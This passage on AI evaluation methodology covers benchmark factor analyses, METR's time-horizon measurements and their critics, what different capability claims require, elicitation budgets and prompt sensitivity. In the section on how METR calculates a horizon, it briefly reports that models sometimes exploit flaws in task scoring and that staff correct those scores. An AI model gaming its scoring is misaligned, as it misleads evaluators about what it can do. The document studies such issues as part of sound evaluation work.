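### The case that a few tasks are enough

If models that do well on one task nearly always do well on others, a large suite mostly repeats the same information. Burnell and colleagues tested this on the results of 29 models on 27 HELM tasks. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved quantities that could account for the correlations among many tests. The scores had an average correlation of 0.56, and three factors explained 82% of their variance. They interpret the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text), and suggest that a few tasks for each factor could replace dozens.

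They warn that the factor model fits poorly, as expected with so few language models, although a second statistical method found much the same three factors. Only two language models, both from OpenAI's InstructGPT series, scored above about 1 on the reasoning factor, and both scored above 3. With only two strong reasoners, any test on which both happened to excel would look like a test of reasoning. In these data, scores on BBQ, a test for social bias, correlate 0.97 with scores on grade-school mathematics problems, but this does not justify skipping the bias test for a model that is good at arithmetic.

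The three factors also responded differently to training. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling. A single overall score would hide this change, so the evidence supports using fewer tasks, but still more than one.

Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face and had 591 left after removing near-duplicates. Scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and one general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with typically 40% to 50% in people. Based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, they had expected four narrower factors, including fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but they found only one, which combined reading with specialist knowledge.

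Ilić and Gignac accept that a narrow choice of tests may have inflated the general factor. Nine of the 12 tests consist of questions from MMLU, so they share a source and an answer format. For instance, scores on the health questions and on the law and ethics questions correlate at 0.98.

A correlation of 0.73 also leaves considerable room for error. The models' scores on each test had an average standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, so predicting a model's score on one test from its score on another would typically be off by 20 × √(1 − 0.73²), or about 14 points. That may be accurate enough to separate a very weak model from a very strong one, but the school could not use it to determine whether its tutoring application can handle geometry.

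Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, offer better evidence for small suites, because they predicted results on tasks of a different kind. They collected 77 models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of scores that capture as much of the variation as possible. One such sum captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three captured about 97%.

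Next, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating these sums to performance on two agent benchmarks. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do. Programming ability mattered most. A developer could therefore get a good estimate of a model's performance as an agent from much cheaper tests.

Such predictions assume that the new model resembles the models used to fit the curve. If a developer trains a model on material that closely matches the standard tests, its scores will rise without a matching improvement in its work as an agent, and the prediction will be too high. Kearns doubts that language models form a stable population. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the available models change quickly. The three analyses used models available by early 2024, so they cannot show that the same correlations hold among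 the leading models of late 2026.

### What the common factor measures

Kearns suspects that the common factor largely reflects model size, since larger models tend to do better at almost everything. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor has a correlation of 0.54 with a model's number of parameters.

Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.64. When Kearns removed the part of each score that an S-shaped curve could predict from the model's size, the average correlation fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the correlation but not most of it.

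Kearns's "structured capabilities model" combines factor analysis with the effect of size. In simplified form it has two equations:

task score = loadings × capabilities + task error

capabilities = weight × log(size) + remainder

The loadings measure how strongly each task depends on each of five capabilities. Ordinary factor analysis uses only the first equation. Ruan and colleagues' method has no term for task error, so the peculiarities of individual tasks can distort its capability estimates. Kearns also transforms the scores beforehand to account for guessing and for accuracy leveling off near 100%.

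In an ordinary factor analysis of the untransformed scores, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all five factors. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an artifact of model size, and that the general ability found by Ilić and Gignac probably is too.

Kearns's own results do not support this explanation. A model with transformed scores but no information about size gave almost the same division (41%, 37% and 14%). The transformation therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made hardly any difference. A factor linked to size could also still be a capability, just as a vocabulary test measures vocabulary even though children's vocabulary grows with age.

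Kearns also compared how well different methods predict scores on a new task. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the capabilities from the other 18, fitted their relationship to that task using the lowest 80% of its scores, and predicted the highest 20%. The figures are mean squared errors on the transformed scale, averaged over the 19 tasks.

| Basis for the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
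| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Principal components, as in Ruan and colleagues' method | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

The structured capabilities model beat the principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks. The difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task, Temporal Sequences. These results are weak evidence that one method is better than the other.

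The comparison with size is more informative, because both methods beat size on all 19 tasks. Scores on other tasks therefore contain useful information that the number of parameters does not. Some of that information may concern the amount and quality of a model's training data. Some may concern the answer format, because all 19 tasks are multiple choice and the leaderboard scores them all by taking the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. Kearns acknowledges that the results may not carry over to open-ended questions.

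### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Factor analysis infers what tasks have in common from the results of a particular group of models, so its findings can change when the group does. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduces a method, General Scales, that starts from the problems instead. It has 18 rubrics, each describing increasing levels of demand for one ability or area of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning or natural science.

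*Scales++* (2025) describes how GPT-4o produces these ratings and uses them to choose small subsets of benchmarks. GPT-4o receives a problem and the rubric for one dimension, then rates from 0 to 5 how much that ability contributes to solving the problem. Repeating this for every dimension gives each problem a profile of demands. The problem about the baker's loaves might get a 1 for quantitative reasoning and a 0 for natural science, while a physics olympiad problem might get a 4 for both.

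Comparing the profiles with a model's successes and failures gives the model an ability level on each scale. A second program, called an assessor, can then predict whether the model will solve a new problem. The assessor also uses a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, which accounts for some of the advantage of multiple choice. *General Scales* reports high predictive power on new problems, including problems from tasks and benchmarks not used to fit the assessor.

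A developer choosing tasks could use the profiles to find redundant ones. Twenty tasks with nearly the same profile add little variety, and if none of them rates above 1 for spatial reasoning, they cannot support a claim that includes geometry. The developer could also look for tasks that make the same mathematical demands but require different amounts of reading. If the model does well only on those with little reading, it probably fails the others because it does not understand the text.

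The scales describe abilities that make sense to people, but a problem may be hard for a language model for reasons that no rubric covers. In the experiments with damaged prompts, for example, stray spaces spoiled models' code. The ratings also come from an AI model, which may repeat the same mistakes across many tasks. If an assessor predicts results well on new tasks, both problems are less likely, but only for tasks that resemble the ones used to check it. A developer who used such ratings to drop half the tasks in a suite would still need to run some of the dropped tasks to check the predictions.

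## METR's time horizons: a capability claim resting on few long tasks

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's chart of these horizons is among the most widely cited evidence on how fast AI is advancing. In January 2026 the chart was based on 228 tasks. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and the horizons of the leading models depend heavily on those 31.

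### How METR calculates a horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that METR lacked valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

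Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. Each model attempts each task about six to eight times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff also look for attempts in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring, and correct those scores. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

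chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / h)^β)

The chance of success is one half when the task length equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, then the longest METR had measured for any model. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

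A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also warns that its human times are probably longer than an expert would need in their own job, because the people it hires start with no knowledge of the project.

### Why the longest tasks matter most

If the curve is right, the information one attempt gives about h is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so it is greatest when p is 50%. A success on a task the model was almost certain to complete hardly changes the estimate of h. The table applies this to a model with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.6.

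| Task length | Predicted success | Information, relative to a 12-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 99.8% | 0.01 |
| 1 minute | 98% | 0.07 |
| 1 hour | 82% | 0.60 |
| 4 hours | 66% | 0.90 |
| 12 hours | 50% | 1.00 |
| 30 hours | 37% | 0.93 |

One 12-hour task is therefore worth about 13 one-minute tasks. METR's suite had many short tasks and none longer than 30 hours, so no data constrained the long-task end of the curve for the strongest models.

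*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* shows how much a fitted horizon can depend on long tasks, though its tasks differ from METR's and the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The model got nearly everything right on ten of the shorter benchmarks, and the fitted horizon was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming the model would fail them all, cut the horizon to about 19 minutes.

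Short tasks can still distort the estimate if a model fails some that should be trivial. The curve predicts almost certain success on them, so a few failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When Barry changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

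### Resampling families, tasks and attempts

METR groups its tasks into about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. It weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others drop out. It then does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts within each task, and refits the curve. The spread of the horizons over many repetitions gives the interval.

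Resampling only the attempts would make the interval far too narrow. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded in half of its attempts at each of the mixed ones, the correlation between two attempts at the same task would be 2/3. By the earlier formula for the effective number of tasks, six attempts at one task would then count as only about 1.4 attempts at different tasks.

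Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent and had the success probabilities given by the curve.

Estimating a horizon precisely therefore takes many tasks. If β is known and there are n independent attempts at tasks near the horizon, the standard error of the natural logarithm of h is about 2 / (β√n). With a β of 0.6, and each task counting as 1.4 independent attempts, an evaluator would need about 64 unrelated tasks at the horizon to estimate it to within a factor of two either way, and more than 600 to estimate it to within 25%.

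Repeated attempts do help with another question, which is whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's shallow curves cannot support some analysts' conclusion that it does. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour on half of the tasks and never fails on the others. It will complete 75% of one-hour tasks and 62.5% of two-hour tasks. The second hour looks safer than the first only because the agent has already failed half of the risky tasks.

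If the risk is constant within each task, as here, the chance of succeeding on a one-hour task twice in a row equals the chance of succeeding on a two-hour task once (62.5% in this example). Repeated attempts could therefore show whether the risk changes, but only if the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested an assumption of this kind on artificial tasks with two open models. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared, and much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. Predicting how a model will do on long tasks from its failure rate on short ones is therefore risky.

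### From 170 tasks to 228

METR's original suite had 170 tasks, 14 of which would take people eight hours or more. The January 2026 version, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*, had 228 tasks, including 31 of that length. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |
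| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |

Adding more long tasks narrowed the uncertainty most for the strongest model. The upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but the interval still ran from under three hours to over twelve. METR had successfully timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than in the original suite, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

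The new tasks also changed the trend. Since 2023, the leading models' time horizon doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. METR notes that the new figure lies within the old one's confidence interval, but that this interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap heavily. It thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

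At the same time, METR changed the software that runs the agents. On the original tasks, switching from the old software to the new lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. But only GPT-4o and o3, of the five models METR compared, had significantly different scores.

In the March note, Barry considered the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, often changing the estimate by a factor of two in either direction. For example, excluding the 34 tasks whose text is public lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a few machine learning research tasks from a collection called RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which its predecessor had failed every time. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop simply shows how much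 a few tasks can affect the estimate.

Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Barry also estimated that one person's time on a task is usually within a factor of three of its true length, and an expert's estimate within a factor of four. With errors this large, the longest task lengths in the data are likely to be overestimates. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though Barry could not rule out that it would have no effect.

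When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

### What the critics found

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by shash42 on the forum LessWrong, objected to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from "just 14 samples". These were the tasks in the range that then determined the leading models' horizons, not the 14 tasks of eight hours or more. In the post's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours but had a horizon of only 59 minutes, because it failed every task between two and four hours. A smooth curve can fall that suddenly only if it predicts near-perfect results on shorter tasks, which the model did not achieve, so the best fit passed below its actual results on tasks of around an hour.

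METR largely accepts this criticism. It had already published wide intervals, and responded by adding long tasks. In *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, another LessWrong discussion, a reader asked METR how hard it was to design new tasks. The reply was that gathering even incomplete human times for two of METR's task collections had taken several researcher-years. It added that most tasks that take people more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained, so longer tasks take more work and are less valid.

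Another criticism is that METR's curve assumes each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

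Their method predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's did. The gain came mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. For the strongest models, the two methods' fitted curves were nearly the same. Their estimates of each model's underlying ability, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. So METR's chart may track ability well even where its scale in minutes is misleading.

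The finding matters more for the future, because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship should stay regular for tasks longer than those in the suite. If difficulty were flat again between, for example, three days and three weeks, a modest improvement would look like a huge jump. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 post, Gregory Lewis worries more broadly that benchmark scores may rank models correctly without showing how far apart they are. Measuring horizons in hours was supposed to solve that problem. Barry, too, calls human time a "very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model.

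Errors in human times affect the trend less than they affect individual horizons. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from late November 2026, included the uncertainty in human times in its estimates. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons' confidence intervals became 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas Barry's correction lowers them.

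The doubling time is more robust because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor too, leaving the time between doublings unchanged. An error that grows proportionally larger with task length would change the doubling time. METR may have introduced such an error if it assigned stronger people to harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. If the one-hour tasks are accurate but those measured at 16 hours would take a typical engineer 32, the four apparent doublings between them would be five, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 2.9.

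### The harder tasks of November 2026

In spring 2026, a METR employee guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that time horizons on this kind of software task would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The employee also suspected that colleagues would struggle to create enough tasks to measure horizons that long.

On 20 November, METR published results on a new suite of harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. That falls between the January suite's two estimates, 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The trend therefore held despite a substantial change of tasks. The 27-hour figure does not settle whether the guess of 100 hours was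 right, because that guess was about tasks like the old ones.

On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people whom METR tested. However, the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. If these estimates are as rough as the earlier ones, the 27 hours are considerably less certain than the doubling time. (Faisal's headline figure of a working week comes from another news report and is higher than METR's own.)

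METR also included tasks that require judgment and have no answer a program could check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

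Models are improving at such work. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas every model a year earlier was clearly below it. But METR has too few judgment tasks to measure how fast models are improving or to estimate a time horizon for this kind of work.

### What checkable software tasks leave out

Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest to use when a program can check for success. A program can also check success on METR's main tasks. If training on checkable problems improves results on them more than on other work, all the tasks will overstate general ability, and adding longer software tasks would not fix this. The bootstrap would not detect the problem either, because it only resamples tasks already in the suite.

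Some evidence supports such an effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress might not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to verify. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when evaluators assess their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

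In other domains, the time a task takes people may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier METR work in which human completion time had little relation to models' success at understanding videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of labour-market tasks. In those domains, a horizon in hours would mean little even with thousands of tasks.

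METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, although it found similar exponential trends in the other areas it examined. It does not claim that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do eight hours of any job. Its results strongly support the claim that models are rapidly becoming able to complete longer, well-specified software tasks. A claim that they can do three days of a researcher's work would need evidence from the judgment tasks, which are few and have weaker results.

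Tests on real work also suggest a gap between measured capability and performance on the job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives these internal horizons as about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively. The ratios are weak evidence against METR's measurements, because Naam's estimates are extrapolated from Epoch's index rather than measured by METR. They are better evidence against using such extrapolations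 to predict how long an AI can work unaided on the tasks that a company's researchers give it.

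## What different kinds of capability claim require

Someone who says a model can do three days of a researcher's work may mean it has done so once, or that an employer could rely on it to do so. People make at least five kinds of claim about what a model can do, and good evidence for one kind may barely support another. The examples in the table are about finding the mistake in a proof.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
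|---|---|---|
| It can do this at least once | It found the mistake in this proof | One checked success, with luck and leaked answers ruled out |
| It does this reliably | It finds the mistake in at least 95% of such proofs | Many attempts on new proofs, in the wordings that users choose |
| It has the general capability | It can reason mathematically | Varied tasks in varied formats, and an argument that they measure one thing |
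| It cannot do this | It cannot find mistakes in proofs | Failures across varied tasks, prompts and tools, after a serious effort to get a success |
| It is better than another model | It finds more mistakes than its rival | Results for both models on the same tasks, under conditions that suit the comparison |

A single success can show that the model is able to find a mistake, but one failure is weak evidence that it can't, because it might have succeeded with a clearer instruction or more time.

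### Competence and performance

The distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does on a particular occasion) comes from cognitive science. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates it with examples from psychology. A native speaker of English who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats than at one in which it rests on a surface. They seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, and may drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

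Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught American Sign Language to one called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar. This is much better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their failure to speak.

Firestone asks researchers to treat machines in the same way. Some image-recognition programs make the seemingly bizarre mistake of labeling a pattern of meaningless stripes "crossword puzzle", but they have to pick from a fixed list of labels, and people given the same list agreed with them more often than chance would predict. In another experiment, nine programs performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, although they easily learned to judge whether two shapes were touching. Firestone finds no such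 explanation for this failure and concludes that those programs probably lacked the ability.

Performance can also exceed competence, as when a student cheats. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely in this direction, doubting a model's successes but taking its failures at face value. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns against both reading human traits into a model's output too easily and dismissing an ability because the model does not show it in a recognizably human way.

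Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle that can make a competent model fail. First, the task may demand something besides the competence being tested. Models asked whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence often did worse than when researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Second, the model may have too little computation available, for example because it has to answer without writing out its reasoning. Third, one process inside the model may interfere with another. Small networks trained on a type of arithmetic still made errors after they had learned a general method, because memorized answers interfered with it.

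### From one success to a general capability

Even when answers are hard to guess, a model given enough attempts will solve some tasks by luck. If it has a 1% chance of guessing the answer on each attempt and makes five attempts at each of 100 tasks, it will solve about five tasks at least once. There is only about a 10% chance that it will solve any task more than once.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, therefore count a task as within a model's "reach" only if the model solved it in at least two independent attempts. They report reliability separately, as the share of successful attempts on tasks within reach. Each attempt could include up to 999 submitted answers, and in half the runs the model was told whether each answer was right. Like Access@k, reach suits users who can recognize a correct answer. When McFadyen and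 colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

Repeated success could still come from a memorized answer, so the evaluator also needs to test the model on an unpublished proof containing a mistake that nobody has discussed.

A reliability claim needs many more successes. To say with 95% confidence that a model finds the mistake in at least 95% of such proofs, an evaluator needs 59 successes in a row on independently chosen proofs. A model with a success rate of exactly 95% would get 59 in a row right less than 5% of the time. One failure raises the requirement to 93 proofs, and a claim of 99% reliability needs 299 successes in a row. For the school with the tutoring application, the attempts would also have to vary the wording as its pupils do. Reliable@k measures reliability under this kind of variation.

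A general claim also depends on what the developer includes in the capability. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* turned the 100 school problems behind GSM-Symbolic into 4,473 tests and gave them to four models. The models handled surface changes to a problem well, but all four were fragile when instructions conflicted or when a problem had an impossible premise. If "mathematical reasoning" includes noticing that a problem has no solution, these failures count against the general claim. They matter less if the developer means only solving well-posed problems.

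### What twenty failures show

Suppose the evaluator gives the model 20 independently sampled proofs and it finds no mistakes. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − p)^20. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

so a true success rate of about 14% is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. A model that finds the mistake in one faulty proof out of seven could be quite useful, and it would be wrong to say that it cannot do the task. The limit falls to 5% after 59 failures and to 1% after 299.

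These figures assume that each failure is on a different proof. A model that fails all five attempts at each of 20 proofs has 100 failures, which would lower the limit to 3% if they were on separate proofs. But if the model always solves or always fails a given proof, as was common on METR's tasks, the extra attempts add no information and the limit stays at 14%.

The limit also applies only to proofs of that kind, tested in that way. If all 20 proofs were in geometry, the result would be little evidence about algebra. If the prompt demanded a one-word reply, the model might have found the mistakes when allowed a longer one. A fault in the test software could make every proof impossible to mark correctly, and then 2,000 failures would be no better evidence than 20. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends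 reading what the model did as well as counting its successes. A pass rate alone cannot show whether software bugs caused the failures, or whether more engineering would turn some of them into successes.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work of adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out a model's best performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats it as essential for identifying dangerous capabilities, because a poor prompt can make a dangerous model look harmless.

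One of the simplest ways to elicit better performance from a model is to let it work longer. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) than evaluators usually allow. The models could also submit several answers, and they summarized their earlier work when they ran out of space. The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget. Where published evaluations use a range of budgets, the gain is measured from the largest one.

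| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

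The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. Telling models whether their answers were right accounted for part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, which was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

The size of the gain depends on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Most of that improvement comes below the table's lowest budget, so an evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens would have missed it.

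A small token budget is especially misleading for claims about long tasks, since an agent needs more tokens for work that takes people longer. In a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model AISI tested could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens. On a set of shorter cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

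A claim that a model cannot do something is more convincing once the model's score has stopped rising with the budget. Even then, McFadyen and colleagues warn that their procedure may be what limits the score, and that other tools or ways of dividing the budget could bring larger gains. For instance, a larger token budget hardly changed HealthBench scores, but allowing repeated answers added 14 points to the success rate under a pass mark that the researchers set. An evaluator can report how hard the team tried and what failed, but this evidence does not fully establish that the model cannot do the task.

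### Missing or unreliable?

Researchers disagree about what it means when a model solves a problem in one form and fails it in another. One dispute concerned letter puzzles such as "If abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?" The answer is "ijkm", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did at least as well as people on these and other types of puzzles.

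Damian Hodel and Jevin West replied in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 failed simple variants of the puzzles that people still solved. In some variants, the prompt supplied a shuffled alphabet, and the model had to work out which letter came next. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found a similar drop in performance. The critics concluded that the models' success depended on how closely the puzzles resembled the training data.

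Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, blamed poor counting instead. To use a shuffled alphabet, a model has to locate letters in a list, and language models of the time counted badly. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run code, which it used to find the letters' positions. Millière and Rathkopf find this explanation plausible, since counting is a separate skill from seeing an analogy.

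However, when GPT-4 could use code to count, it could also reason step by step, and usually did, whereas without code it had to reply with only the answer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the reasoning. Webb and colleagues can still reject the claim that GPT-4 could not solve such puzzles, because one setup in which it solves them is enough. The critics' results remain good evidence against a claim that GPT-4 could solve them reliably without help.

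The same disagreement arises when only the wording changes. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than about five points, but for up to 23% of questions, the result with the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. In many cases a model failed the original but succeeded on a paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the model had the knowledge but did not retrieve it consistently.

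Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no attempt, and those don't show whether the model has hidden knowledge. On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5's result changed for 21.8% of questions. But it answered only 9.1% of the original questions correctly, and 6.8% by majority across the wordings, so at most 15.9% could have changed to or from a correct answer.

Models did somewhat better when they paraphrased the question for themselves, which is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than a single correct answer among many wordings. A paraphrase adds no facts, so a model that improves in this way probably had the knowledge already. A single correct answer may be a lucky guess, particularly when a question has few plausible answers.

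According to *Just aware enough* (2026), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin define a model as having a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tries", under appropriate conditions. On this definition, the dispute is partly about which conditions are appropriate. A programmer who can find a good wording and keep it may fairly say that the model has the capability, while the school may fairly disagree because its pupils choose the wording. *Position* takes a similarly practical view of paraphrases, using them to test whether a conclusion is stable rather than to find the model's one true level of ability.

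### One prompt for all models or the best for each

The choice of prompts can distort comparisons between models. A shared prompt may happen to suit one model better than the others, while giving each model its own best prompt makes the result depend partly on the skill and effort of whoever wrote the prompts.

*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) calls the first approach model-centric and the second application-centric. It argues that a company choosing a model for a product should use the second, since the company will adapt the prompt to whichever model it buys. The study tested five models from 2024 on eight datasets, five of them from the software company SAP. A program repeatedly revised the instructions for each model and kept a revision only if it raised the score on separate validation examples.

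The average Kendall correlation between model rankings before and after optimization was 0.23, so about 38% of model pairs changed order. Optimization raised the best score on every dataset, although it lowered some individual models' scores. The researchers did not repeat the optimization, so some of the reordering may be chance. On OpenBookQA, for example, the order changed a lot although the scores hardly changed, which suggests that the models were nearly tied.

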